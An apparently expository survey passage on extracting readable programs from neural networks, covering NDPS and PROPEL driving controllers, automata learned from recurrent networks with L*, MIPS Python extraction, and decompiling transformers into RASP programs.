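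Relations between objects are hard for a tree to represent even when it receives coordinates. Whether the ball is to the left of the paddle depends on two inputs, and a tree that tests one input at a time can only approximate the comparison with many tests. An oblique tree, or a program that can subtract one input from another, needs only one. Hand-made inputs also help. When Farooq and Iqbal gave their trees only the 14 raw observations, fidelity was 78.2%. Adding inputs such as the distance to the nearest target and the messages received raised it to 97.9% at the same depth.

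This is why Bastani and colleagues and Kohler and colleagues gave their trees lists of objects instead of images. Bastani and colleagues consider this reasonable for safety-critical systems, because most proofs require the environment to be described as objects anyway. But a proof about the tree assumes that the list is correct. If a neural network produces the list from camera images, that network is as unreadable as the original policy, and an error in it can make a verified tree take the wrong action.

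## Driving and control programs found by imitating a neural policy

A program can do things that are awkward for a decision tree, such as adding up the last five readings of a sensor. But there are far too many possible programs to try them all. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) had a person decide in advance what form the program could take, and used a neural policy to guide the search within those limits.

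### The sketch and the search

Their main test was TORCS, a car-racing simulator in which the policy receives readings from 29 sensors and controls the accelerator and the steering. The person writes a sketch, a grammar that lists the permitted building blocks and the ways to combine them. The sketch for TORCS permits PID controllers, a standard tool of control engineering. A PID controller tries to hold a sensor reading at a target, and its output is

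c₁ × (current error) + c₂ × (sum of recent errors) + c₃ × (latest change in the error)

where the error is the target minus the reading. The sketch also permits if-then-else branches that switch between controllers. The search has to find the sensors, the conditions for switching and the constants.

The search algorithm, NDPS (neurally directed program search), works as follows.

1. Train a neural policy with reinforcement learning, let it drive a lap, and record the sensor readings and its actions.
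2. Generate programs from the sketch that roughly imitate this record, drive each one in the simulator, and start from the one with the highest reward.
3. Extend the record as in DAgger, with the readings from a lap driven by the current program and the network's actions for them.
4. Generate programs with a similar structure, shorter ones first, and fit their constants to bring their actions as close as possible to the network's. Keep the closest program.
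5. Return to step 3 until the reward stops improving.

NDPS imitates the network only as a means of increasing the reward, and it uses the reward to decide when to stop. Verma and colleagues use imitation because the distance between the program's actions and the network's is easier to optimize than the reward, which accumulates over a whole lap and can change erratically when the program changes slightly.

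### A driving program, line by line

NDPS found the following accelerator program on Aalborg, the harder of the two training tracks. The notation is simplified.

```
if position is between -0.001 and 0.001:
    target = 0.44
else:
    target = 0.40
acceleration = 3.97 * (target - rpm)
             + 0.01 * (sum of target - rpm over the last 5 readings)
             + 48.79 * (previous rpm - rpm)
```

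The first four lines set a target engine speed on a scale from 0 to 1. The target is 0.44 if the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track and 0.40 otherwise. The next line presses the accelerator harder the further the engine speed is below the target. The line after that corrects persistent errors, but its constant is so small that it has little effect. The last line eases off the accelerator when the engine speed is rising and presses it harder when the speed is falling.

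The last line usually has the largest effect on the output. When the car is off-centre and the engine speed has been steady at 0.35, the output is about 0.20. If the speed has just risen from 0.34 to 0.35, the last line contributes −0.49 and the output falls to about −0.29, although the speed is still below its target.

The steering program is a single PID controller that tries to keep the car in the middle:

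steering = −0.97 × position − 0.05 × (sum of the last 5 positions) + 49.98 × (previous position − position)

The two programs show that the car uses only two of its 29 sensors, neither of which measures the road ahead. The car therefore cannot brake before a bend and has to keep to an engine speed that is safe for the whole track, which would explain much of its performance.

### Slower laps and smoother steering

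Verma and colleagues compared NDPS with its teacher network and with versions of the search that each omitted one component. The table gives average lap times in minutes and seconds.

| | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher network | 0:54 | 1:50 |
| NDPS program | 1:02 | 2:39 |
| Program without branches | 1:02 | 2:45 |
| Search without a network | 2:07 | none in 12 hours |
| Search without step 3 | none in 12 hours | none in 12 hours |
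| Search without a sketch | none in 12 hours | none in 12 hours |

The program was 13% slower than the network on the easier track and 45% slower on Aalborg. It steered much more smoothly. The standard deviation of its steering actions was about a quarter of the network's on both tracks.

The program also performed better than the network when sensors failed. When Verma and colleagues blocked the two sensors that the program uses, each with a probability of 50%, the program drove 1,976 metres on the easier track before crashing, while the network drove 21 metres. On four tracks that neither had seen in training, the program finished every time and the network always crashed.

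The program steers too differently from the network to be a close copy of it. Verma and colleagues report lap times and rewards but no measure of fidelity, so the program is useful as a replacement driver but is of little use for understanding how the network drives.

Some of the lost performance comes from the search for the program's constants. On cart-pole, where 195 counts as solved, the network scored 198. With the same sketch, the program scored 143 when a statistical optimiser set the constants and 183 when a constraint solver set them.

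### Does slow driving explain the transfer?

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the program worked on new tracks because it drove slowly. They trained neural policies with the same algorithm but halved the reward for speed along the track.

Of 30 such networks, 13 learned to complete the easier training track. Ten of the 13 also finished one unseen track, and nine finished the other. On Aalborg, only four of 15 networks learned to complete the track, but all four also finished both unseen tracks and were faster than the NDPS program on all three.

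A cautious reward closed most of the gap, which undermines the claim that networks transfer badly because they are networks. But training was still unreliable, since more than half of the networks never learned the track they were trained on.

Rajabpour and colleagues found a similar confound in Karel, a grid world. In earlier work there, programs had transferred from small grids to 100-by-100 grids, but networks had not. The programs received only the cells next to the agent, while one of the networks received the whole grid. When Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the local view and its own last action, it got a perfect score on the large grids in four of five tasks. The programs' advantage had come largely from their inputs, which a person had chosen when designing the programming language.

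### PROPEL: alternating between network and program

In NDPS, the sketch doesn't constrain how the teacher network is trained, so the network may drive in a way that no program the sketch permits can imitate. In *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Le and colleagues (2019) proposed PROPEL, which keeps the teacher close to the current program.

1. Start with a program π.
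2. Hold π fixed and add a neural correction f, so that the action in state s is π(s) + λf(s), where λ is a small number. Train f with reinforcement learning to improve the combined policy.
3. Search for a new program that imitates the combined policy, using DAgger.
4. Return to step 2 with the new program.

The method uses a neural correction because reinforcement learning usually improves a policy by following a gradient, the direction in which small changes to the parameters help most, and a program with branches often has no usable gradient. Step 3 projects the improved policy back onto the set of permitted programs. NDPS and VIPER in effect do this projection once, with a fixed teacher.

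Verma and colleagues prove that, over T rounds, the average cost of PROPEL's programs exceeds the cost of the best permitted program by an amount of the order of

σ√(1/T + ε) + β

where σ measures the random error in the gradient, β its systematic error, and ε the error of the projection. The errors do not build up from round to round, but they don't disappear either. However long PROPEL runs, σ√ε + β remains.

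The proof assumes that the cost is convex, meaning that the cost of averaging two policies' actions is never higher than the average of their costs. Driving can violate this. If one policy passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right, the averaged policy drives straight into it. The proof also takes ε as given, but nothing ensures that the search finds a program close to the best one. The bound is a reason to think the method is sensible, but the evidence that it works in TORCS comes from the experiments.

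### PROPEL against one-off extraction

Verma and colleagues ran each method 25 times on five tracks. The table gives median lap times in seconds and, in brackets, the share of runs that crashed. "Crash" means more than half of the runs failed to complete a lap.

| | G-Track | E-Road | Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Alpine-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written controller | 313 (0%) | 323 (0%) | 244 (0%) | 340 (0%) | 403 (0%) |
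| Neural policy | 79 (24%) | 90 (28%) | 101 (40%) | crash (68%) | crash (92%) |
| NDPS program | 108 (24%) | 127 (28%) | 163 (40%) | crash (68%) | crash (92%) |
| PROPEL program | 94 (4%) | 119 (4%) | 147 (12%) | 125 (16%) | 257 (16%) |
| VIPER tree | 84 (24%) | 88 (28%) | 111 (40%) | crash (68%) | crash (92%) |
| PROPEL tree | 78 (4%) | 79 (4%) | 110 (16%) | 119 (24%) | 236 (36%) |

On tracks that both finished, PROPEL's programs were 6% to 13% faster than those from NDPS. They also crashed far less often. NDPS and VIPER crashed exactly as often as the neural policy, which suggests that one-off extraction cannot produce a program that finishes a track if the neural policy never learned to finish it.

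However, PROPEL had a large advantage in this comparison because it started from the hand-written controller in the first row, which is slow but never crashes. When Verma and colleagues started PROPEL from a neural policy instead, it also failed on several tracks, so the low crash rates are probably due largely to the hand-written controller. Learning made the programs faster, and the final ones were between 1.6 and 3.3 times as fast as the controller. Starting NDPS from the same controller would be a fairer test of the alternating procedure.

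The transfer results are also less impressive than in 2018. When trained on one of the five tracks and tested on another, the typical PROPEL program finished in 10 of the 20 possible pairings, and the neural policy finished in two. Eight of the 20 involve training on Ruudskogen or Alpine-2, which the neural policy had not learned to complete. In the other 12, the typical PROPEL program finished five and the neural policy two. PROPEL programs trained on Aalborg mostly crashed on Alpine-2, which the NDPS program trained on Aalborg had completed in 2018.

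### Formulas for artificial-life agents

NDPS and PROPEL start a new search for every policy. In *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (preprint, 6 November 2026), Wang, Bulitko and colleagues trained a transformer to write the formula directly. Their teacher networks control agents in an artificial-life simulation, a grid world where agents eat grass, reproduce and die. Each network has about 300 weights, which evolve through mutation. It receives 11 numbers, including the amount of grass in each direction and the agent's age, and picks one of five actions: left, up, right, down or stay.

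Wang and colleagues generated 450,100 random formulas from a grammar and trained the transformer to recover each formula from examples of its inputs and outputs. Given 64 examples of an agent's choices, the transformer writes a formula for that agent in about 0.6 seconds. Across 243 agents, its formulas had higher average fidelity than those from a genetic search that ran for 45 minutes per agent. Preparing the transformer took about 28 hours on a graphics processor, so it saves time over the genetic search after about 40 agents. They also fitted decision trees, but they claim an advantage in fidelity only over the genetic search.

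For one agent, the transformer wrote

argmax(grass left, grass up, grass right, age)

where argmax returns the position of the largest value. The agent moves left, up or right, wherever there is most grass, unless its age (on a scale from 0 to 1) exceeds all three amounts, in which case it moves down. It never checks whether there is any grass below. This formula matched 509 of the network's 512 test actions.

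That is a fidelity of 99%, measured on random inputs, with each value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Fidelity in the simulation could be quite different, because a living agent's age rises steadily and the grass around it depends on where it has been. The sample of agents also favours simple formulas. Wang and colleagues selected 243 of 5.6 million agents, partly by requiring that at least 75% of an agent's actions were the ones that gained the most energy, and a grammar with an argmax operator suits such agents well.

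They then had each agent periodically turn its own network into a formula, retrain the network on the formula's outputs, and send the formula to another agent, which retrained its network in the same way. In a small environment, agents that did this lived longer. But the grammar in that experiment contained only one formula, "move towards the most grass", so every agent got the same formula regardless of what its network computed. The improvement came entirely from the researchers' knowledge of what is good for an agent. The effect disappeared in a larger environment with the full grammar. Since the environment and the grammar both changed, it is unclear which change was the cause.

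### Programs written by language models

Language models can now propose programs without a hand-written grammar. In *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a language model receives images of how a Python program behaved and revises the code. The resulting programs performed about as well as a neural policy at landing a spacecraft and driving a car. Hu and colleagues did not compare them with extracted programs, partly because extraction first requires training a strong network.

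Zheng, Ren and He (2026), in *Program Distillation*, had language models write, test and revise programs for 27 control tasks. The best model's programs averaged 0.728 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.656 for neural policies trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. Most of the lead came from tasks with discrete actions (0.864 against 0.733), some of which involve finding a path on a known map. On continuous control, the scores were 0.633 and 0.603, but this difference may be due to chance because PPO had only one training run per task.

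Zheng and colleagues call this distillation, with the language model as the teacher. Unlike extraction from a trained policy, it has no network that already does the task and whose actions the program should match, so fidelity has no clear meaning here.

The source of the knowledge is also harder to trace. Anyone can see what a designer put into a sketch, but a language model's contribution is hidden in its weights. For example, Rajabpour and colleagues had a language model write programs for finding a path through a sparse maze. After 21 rounds it produced breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm that was almost certainly in its training data.

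### What came from the network and what from the grammar

The published accelerator programs for TORCS make it possible to partly separate the two sources. All three programs branch once on the car's position and use a PID controller for the engine speed on each side of the branch, with the same constants but a different target.

| Program | Targets | c₁ | c₂ | c₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDPS, Aalborg | 0.44 and 0.40 | 3.97 | 0.01 | 48.79 |
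| NDPS, CG-Speedway-1 | 0.64 and 0.60 | 0.95 | 5.02 | 43.89 |
| PROPEL | 0.45 and 0.39 | 3.54 | 0.03 | 53.39 |

These programs are readable mostly because they use the PID form, which an engineer recognises at once. That form came from the sketch. The search, guided by the network, chose the two sensors and the constants c₁ to c₃. It is not clear where the targets came from, because the 2018 paper describes them as known constants and the 2019 paper describes them as learned parameters.

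Without the network, the program that the search found for the easier track took more than twice as long per lap, and the search found nothing on Aalborg. Even with the network's help, the search found nothing on either track without the sketch, which limited it to programs that a person had already declared readable.

The program's simplicity reflects the sketch and the preference for short programs, so it is not evidence that the network's policy was simple. The sketch allowed conditions on all 29 sensors and up to five nested branches, so the search could have produced a program that responds to the road ahead. However, NDPS tries shorter programs first, and when two programs have lap times within a second of each other, it returns the one with fewer branches. The network lapped Aalborg 49 seconds faster than the program and probably used information that the program leaves out.

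## Python code extracted from recurrent networks

NDPS searched for programs in a form that a person had fixed in advance. A recurrent network gives researchers more to start from, because it already works like a loop in a program. At each step, it updates its memory vector h and produces an output:

new h = f(old h, current item), output = g(new h)

Here f and g are ordinary neural networks. If the items come from a short list of symbols and h takes only a limited number of distinguishable values, a lookup table can replace each network. The two tables form a finite-state machine, which a programmer can turn into code.

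### Automata learned by querying a network

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) describes two older methods of deciding which memory vectors count as the same state. One, published by Omlin and Giles in 1996, divides each dimension of the memory into equal intervals and treats each resulting box as a state. This was feasible for their networks, which had eight memory values, but 50 values with two intervals each would give 2⁵⁰ boxes, about a million billion. The other method sorts the memory vectors into clusters, but the user has to guess the number of clusters beforehand.

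Weiss and colleagues instead used L*, a 1987 algorithm that learns an automaton (here, a finite-state machine that accepts or rejects strings) from two kinds of query. A membership query is a request to find out whether a given string is accepted, which the researchers answer by running the network. If adding the same ending to two strings makes the network accept one and reject the other, the two strings must lead to different states. An equivalence query is a request to find out whether a proposed automaton agrees with the network on every string, and to supply a counterexample if it doesn't. Nobody can check infinitely many strings, so the researchers compare the proposal with a second, rough automaton, which they build by dividing the memory space into a few regions. When the two automata disagree on a string, the researchers run the network on it to see which is wrong. If the proposal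 is wrong, L* receives the string as a counterexample and continues. If the rough automaton is wrong, the researchers split one of its regions and compare again.

On networks trained on random languages that require a ten-state automaton, L* nearly always produced an automaton with 10 or 11 states within 30 seconds. On average, the automata agreed with their networks on at least 99.8% of test strings, even for strings of 1,000 symbols. Dividing the same networks' memory into intervals often produced more than 60,000 states, and the extraction was still unfinished after 1,000 seconds.

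The search for counterexamples also exposes errors in the network. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, Weiss and colleagues found that it accepts "25.net", which has no @ sign. But they could not extract a useful automaton from this network. After three minutes, L* proposed one with 134 states, which agreed with the network on the training strings about as often as chance. They suspect that the network's behaviour is too complicated for any small automaton to reproduce.

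### From memory vectors to Python

An automaton's states are only numbered, so a reader of a table with 100 states has to work out what each one stands for. In *Opening the AI Black Box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) also try to recover what the states mean. Their method, MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), describes the states with a few bits or integers and looks for formulas that update them.

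1. Find the smallest recurrent network that solves the task.
2. Rewrite its weights in a simpler but equivalent form.
3. Run the network on many inputs and group the memory vectors into clusters.
4. Assign a few bits or integers to each cluster.
5. Write lookup tables that give the new values and the output for every combination of old values and input.
6. Find the shortest formula for each table and insert the formulas into a Python loop.

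In step 1, five numbers describe the size of a network: the length of the memory vector, and the width and depth of f and g. MIPS ranks the roughly 75 million possible sizes in a fixed order of preference. It tries sizes at increasing intervals along this list until one of five training runs gets a perfect test score, then narrows the search to find the smallest size that works. About a quarter of the tasks needed only one number as memory, and the most demanding needed 81. The sizes often fit the task. For example, the smallest network that could output the item from k steps earlier had k + 1 memory values, enough for the current item and the k before it.

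### Putting the weights in a normal form

Even the smallest network has weights that look random, partly because many sets of weights produce the same outputs. Suppose the memory is a single number and the output is three times that number. If the memory instead holds twice that number and the output is 1.5 times the memory, the same inputs still give the same outputs. With several memory values, we can multiply the memory vector by any invertible matrix A and adjust the weights to compensate. The matrix W that carries the memory from one step to the next then becomes AWA⁻¹.

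MIPS uses this freedom to simplify the network. It first rescales the memory so that its values vary equally in all directions, which makes later calculations more stable. It then puts W in Jordan normal form, which minimizes the interaction between memory values. A further transformation simplifies how the input enters the memory, and another removes constants that have no effect on later steps. Finally, MIPS rounds every weight within 0.01 of an integer to that integer.

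For the sum of the last five numbers, the program extracted without these steps contains lines such as `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480`. With them, the whole update is `next_a = x`, `next_b = a`, `next_c = b`, `next_d = c` and `next_e = d`, and the output is `a+b+c+d+e`. Each new number is stored in `a` and moves to the next variable at each step. Unlike the first program, this one is easy to recognize as correct.

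### Reading integers from a lattice

When a network stores integers, its memory vectors lie on a lattice, a regular grid that may be stretched, slanted and shifted. Some points are usually missing because the corresponding integers never occurred. Michaud and colleagues illustrate the decoding with a one-dimensional memory that takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7.

The gaps between neighbouring values are 1.5, 3.0 and 1.5. The largest number that divides all of them is 1.5, so this is the spacing. Subtracting an offset of 0.2 from each value and dividing by 1.5 gives 1, 2, 4 and 5. The method works even though 3 is missing, because it calculates the spacing from all the gaps together. In several dimensions, MIPS finds the largest common divisor of the areas or volumes of the cells between lattice points. Real memory values are noisy, so MIPS accepts a remainder close to zero and tries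 several tolerances.

The offset is partly arbitrary. An offset of 1.7 would give 0, 1, 3 and 4, which fit equally well. This probably explains the strange constants in many of the extracted programs. For instance, the program that repeats the current number x stores 99 − x and outputs 99 minus the stored value.

### Binary addition

For binary addition, the network receives two strings of ten bits, lowest bit first, and must output the bits of their sum. Its memory vector has two values. When Michaud and colleagues plotted 10,000 of these vectors, the points formed four tight clusters. Four clusters can represent two bits, but the plot doesn't show which cluster stands for which pair of bits. MIPS therefore tries all 24 possible labellings and keeps the one that gives the shortest program.

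In that labelling, bit a is the output and bit b is the carry, the 1 that moves to the next column when a column adds up to more than 1. The lookup table below uses c and d for the two input bits and omits the old value of a, which makes no difference.

| Old carry b | c | d | New output a | New carry b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
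| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

MIPS now needs a formula for each of the last two columns. It can always build one candidate by listing the rows that give a 1 and joining them with "or". If the result depends only on how many of the inputs are 1, MIPS also tries a formula based on their sum. Here the new output is 1 when an odd number of the three bits are 1, which is `b ^ c ^ d` in Python, and the new carry is 1 when their sum exceeds 1. The complete program is shown below with clearer names (a is now `output` and b is `carry`) and without a few redundant lines.

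```
def add(first, second):
    carry = 0
    result = []
    for column in range(10):
        c, d = first[column], second[column]
        output = carry ^ c ^ d
        carry = int(carry + c + d > 1)
        result.append(output)
    return result
```

To add 3 and 1, the program reads their bits from lowest to highest, as 1, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 0, followed by zeros. The first column adds up to 2, so the output is 0 and the carry is 1. The second column is 1 + 0 plus the carry, which also gives 0 and a carry of 1. The third column contains only the carry, so the output is 1. The result, 0, 0, 1, is 4.

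This is the ripple-carry adder, a standard circuit design, and MIPS found it without examples of human code. Michaud and colleagues translated the program by hand into Dafny, a language with a built-in theorem prover, and proved that it adds correctly. They describe the proof as covering any binary numbers, but the Dafny code requires strings of exactly ten bits. There are only about a million pairs of such strings, so a computer could also have checked every pair.

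As with the tree for toy Pong, the proof applies only to the extracted model. The network and the extracted program both gave perfect answers in testing, so fidelity and accuracy are the same on the test inputs. They can differ on other inputs, because rounding the memory and choosing the shortest formula may remove errors that the network makes. The email network also had a perfect test score, and a program extracted from a network like that could be unfaithful to it by classifying "25.net" correctly when the network does not.

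### Correct programs that are hard to read

Some of the extracted programs are much longer than necessary. Python can compute whether two bits are both 1 with `c and d`, but MIPS produced a program with two memory bits, and its formula for one of them lists six alternatives, each with four conditions. The program is correct, but part of its memory depends on earlier inputs and never affects the output. The network probably stored this unused information, and the extraction reproduced it.

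### Which tasks MIPS solved

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks, each of which turns one or two lists of numbers into a new list. They had removed every task their networks could not learn perfectly, so the results measure only how often extraction works after training succeeds. MIPS solved 32 tasks. The table groups them by the kind of formula MIPS had to find.

| Kind of formula | Tasks | Solved |
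|---|---|---|
| Linear | 18 | 17 |
| Boolean | 15 | 10 |
| Other integer formulas | 27 | 5 |
| None expected to work | 2 | 0 |

More than half of the 32 successful programs are linear, and 14 only copy or add up recent inputs. Five tasks, for example, consist of outputting the number from one, two, three, four or five steps back. The overall success rate of 52% therefore depends heavily on how many variants of an easy task the benchmark includes. MIPS solved fewer than a fifth of the integer tasks that need more than a linear formula.

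Michaud and colleagues identify two main causes of failure. The first is noise. In the task of computing the difference between the absolute values of two successive numbers, the memory nearly forms a lattice, but a few entries in the lookup table are wrong, so no exact formula fits. They point out that a person could still guess the rule from the table. The second cause is that some networks compute with continuous quantities. This happened when the task was to output the most frequent number so far, and the memory did not break up into separate states.

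The limits of the search probably explain some of the other failures. For nonlinear integer formulas, MIPS tries expressions of up to six symbols. In base-3 addition, the obvious formula for the output digit is (b + c + d) mod 3, which has seven symbols. Adding up numbers modulo 3 takes only five symbols, and MIPS solved it. But MIPS failed on the same task modulo 4, where the formula is just as short, so something must have gone wrong at an earlier stage.

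The number of ways to label the clusters also limits the method. Three bits give eight clusters and 40,320 labellings, which a computer can check. Trying every labelling would probably be impractical for four bits, which give 16 clusters and about 21 trillion labellings. Consistent with this, MIPS found a program for the parity of the last three bits but not for the last four.

### The comparison with GPT-4 Turbo

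Michaud and colleagues also gave the tasks to GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest model in January 2024. It solved 30 of them. Both methods solved 19 tasks, MIPS alone solved 13, GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11, and neither solved the other 19.

GPT-4 Turbo had far less data to work with than MIPS. It saw two lists of ten elements, an input and the matching output, and had three attempts to write a program. Many rules fit ten examples, so a wrong program does not necessarily mean that the model was unable to write the right one. The networks behind MIPS trained for at least 10,000 steps on 4,096 sequences at a time, about 40 million sequences in all. Michaud and colleagues stress that the benchmark can never show that MIPS outperforms a language model, because language models can write many programs that MIPS cannot.

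The comparison is also out of date. Several generations of coding models have followed, and current ones can run a program and use the result to revise the code over many rounds, as in the control tasks of Zheng and colleagues. *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (2026) describes a setup in which a separate program checks a language model's code against a formal specification and can make the model try again. We therefore can't infer from MIPS's two-task lead over GPT-4 Turbo how it would compare with current models. The benchmark still shows that a program can be recovered from a trained network's memory without any human code to imitate.

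### Controllers with proofs for inputs of any length

The adder program stops after ten bits, and a finite-state machine cannot store a number of unlimited length. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) avoid these limits in *Differentiable Exact Learning* by keeping the network's own memory small and letting it read and write symbols on a grid that grows as needed. At each step, the network reads one cell, writes a symbol there and moves. It also updates its memory vector by multiplying it by a matrix that depends on the symbol it read. The network is therefore closely related to state-space models, which are recurrent networks that also update their memory linearly.

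In one version, each column of these matrices holds the probabilities of moving to each possible next state. To extract a finite-state machine, the researchers pick the most probable state in each column. They did this for addition, multiplication and a universal interpreter, which is a controller that can carry out any program written on the grid. They proved that the extracted machines are correct for inputs of any length. The proofs for the networks depend on further assumptions, which Papazov and colleagues support only with experiments.

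The networks needed very little data. For binary addition, 25 examples with numbers of at most three digits were enough for correct results up to 5,000 digits, the largest size tested. But each example recorded every symbol a hand-written procedure read or wrote and every move it made, leaving out only its internal state. MIPS, by contrast, had to recover its algorithms from inputs and outputs alone. The new method is therefore good evidence that exact extraction is possible, but weaker evidence that it can uncover an algorithm nobody has written down.

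Ordinary training may not produce a clean state machine. In *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning*, Fishell, Kouteili and Santolucito (2026) compared state-space models with algorithms that learn automata directly. The state-space models needed orders of magnitude more data and failed to learn the state structure. The researchers therefore learned an automaton first and used it to set the model's initial weights, which made training two to five times faster. They also proved that a state-space model can represent any finite-state machine whose output depends only on its state. However, their construction gives the model the current state along with each symbol, so it does not show that a model given only the symbols could do the same.

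### Larger inputs and larger memories

Two other papers deal with inputs that don't come from a short list of symbols. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) extracts automata that can process infinitely many inputs, such as vectors of decimal numbers. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from recurrent policies with many possible observations and actions, where automata learning tends to work poorly. It trains a second network to imitate the policy with a fixed number of memory states, then reads the controller from that network. Language models can also propose the code, as in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026), which does this for parts of transformers.

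The main obstacles to extracting code from large networks remain. MIPS begins by training the smallest network that solves a task perfectly, so it extracts code from a network made for that purpose rather than one already in use. For most practical tasks, no network is perfect, and a much smaller one would not perform well enough.

Memory size is a further problem. *GHOST* (2026) gives the dimensions of Mamba2-1.3B, a state-space language model with 1.3 billion parameters. Each of its 48 layers has a memory of 64 × 64 × 128 numbers, for a total of about 25 million. The largest memory in the MIPS benchmark had 81 numbers, and MIPS failed on that task. Even if each of the 25 million numbers held only one bit, no computer could write out the table of states.

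Large networks also tend to store several features in the same dimensions, which is called superposition. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links this to individual neurons being poor units of interpretation. A little sharing does not prevent extraction. For the parity of the last two bits, MIPS decoded two bits from a memory of one number because the four clusters were still separate points on a line.

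Integers are harder to decode. Suppose one memory value stores k₁ + 1.414k₂ for integers k₁ and k₂. The pairs (3, 0) and (0, 2) give 3 and 2.83, which are 0.17 apart, while (7, 0) and (0, 5) give 7 and 7.07, which are only 0.07 apart. As the integers grow, the smallest gaps keep shrinking until they are smaller than the noise, and there is no common spacing for the lattice method to find.

Small networks can also be difficult to understand. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, all trained on algorithmic tasks. *AlgZoo* sets a demanding standard for fully understanding a network and states that the field is not close to meeting it, even for models this small.

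## Programs and formulas extracted from transformers

A transformer processes all positions in a sequence in parallel, and each position can use information from earlier ones. Unlike a recurrent network, it has no loop that a researcher could turn into Python code, so extracting programs from transformers required a different target language.

### A programming language for transformers

A transformer turns each token into a vector and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. Each layer then updates these vectors with two kinds of component. An attention head compares a position with itself and all earlier ones, gives each a weight, and adds a weighted average of their information to that position's vector. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small ordinary network) transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix converts each vector into a score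 for every possible next token.

RASP, short for Restricted Access Sequence Processing, is a family of small programming languages with matching operations. `select` sets how strongly each position attends to the others, `aggregate` averages a variable over the selected positions, and element-wise operations do the work of an MLP. Three lines are enough to find the most frequent letter in a string:

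```
shares = aggregate(all positions so far, token)
scores = project(shares)
prediction = softmax(scores)
```

At each position, the variable `token` holds a 1 for the letter there and a 0 for every other letter. For the string abb, averaging over the three positions gives 1/3 for a and 2/3 for b. The second line uses these averages as scores, which softmax turns into probabilities, so b is the most probable answer.

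Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced the programming language RASP in 2021, four years after their work on extracting automata from recurrent networks. In 2023, Lindner and colleagues published Tracr, a compiler that turns a RASP program into the weights of a transformer. Several researchers then tried to recover the programs from transformers that Tracr had built, and others trained transformers under restrictions that keep them translatable into programs. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), Huang, Bakalova and colleagues extracted programs from transformers trained in the ordinary way. Their method first rewrites the whole network as a very long program, then removes everything the network's behaviour doesn't depend on.

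### One variable for every path

The rewritten program is in D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), a dialect of RASP that weights positions with softmax, as transformers do. The program has a separate variable for every path that information can take through the network.

In the first layer, each position has two kinds of information, the token and the position itself. An attention head multiplies a sum of these two at one position by a similar sum at another. Expanding this product gives four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each term becomes one `select` statement, and its learned matrices multiply into a single matrix. For the token–token term, this matrix has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, so a person can look up how strongly one token attends to another. The size of the matrix doesn't depend on the length of the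 network's internal vectors.

Before each attention or MLP step, a GPT-2-style transformer normalises its vectors by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Because the standard deviation depends on the whole vector, the vector can't be split into separate variables. Huang and colleagues assume that replacing the standard deviation with a constant has almost no effect on the output. They prove that if the replacement has no effect at all, the D-RASP program computes exactly the same function as the transformer. They also cite earlier work in which language models, after some further training, ran without this normalisation and lost little performance.

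The program is far too long to read, though. A transformer with one layer and one head takes only 13 lines, but with four heads per layer, every layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, because each variable is kept alongside four attended versions and splitting the MLP by input doubles the total. Four layers turn the two initial variables into 20,000. In the fourth layer, each head also needs a `select` statement for every pair of the 2,000 variables that reach it, which makes 16 million statements for the four heads.

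### Cutting the program down

To shorten the program without ever writing out all 16 million lines, Huang and colleagues put an adjustable gate on each connection in the network. A closed gate replaces the connection's signal with a learned constant that is the same for every input. They train the gates to keep the output probabilities close to the original network's, with a penalty for each open gate. This is a causal test, because a connection stays only if cutting it would noticeably change the output.

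1. Prune the connections between whole components, such as from one attention head to a later MLP. During this stage, also train the constants that replace the standard deviations.
2. Split the surviving connections into paths and prune those. Where possible, also split each MLP into smaller ones with a single input each.
3. Multiply out the remaining attention comparisons and prune the individual terms.
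4. Try to replace each remaining matrix or MLP with a named primitive from a library, such as "same token" or "previous position", and keep the replacement if the program still matches the network well enough.

A stronger penalty gives a shorter but less faithful program. Huang and colleagues therefore ran the procedure with many penalties and chose the shortest program that matched the network on at least 90% of inputs.

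For the task of finding the most frequent letter, decompiling a one-layer transformer produced a program of 56 lines, and decompiling a four-layer transformer produced one of 16,201,616 lines. Pruning reduced both to the same three-line program, shown above.

The extraction worked even though the four-layer transformer was much larger than the task required. This is an advantage over MIPS, which needed the smallest network that could solve the task.

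### A program for copying

In one task, the transformer receives a list of different numbers (such as 14, 23, 6, 9) followed by a separator, and has to repeat the list. The extracted program is shown here in simplified notation, without the special rules for the separator and other markers.

```
before = aggregate(position just before this one, token)
next   = aggregate(positions where before == current token, token)
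scores = project(next) + small preference for the end marker
prediction = softmax(scores)
```

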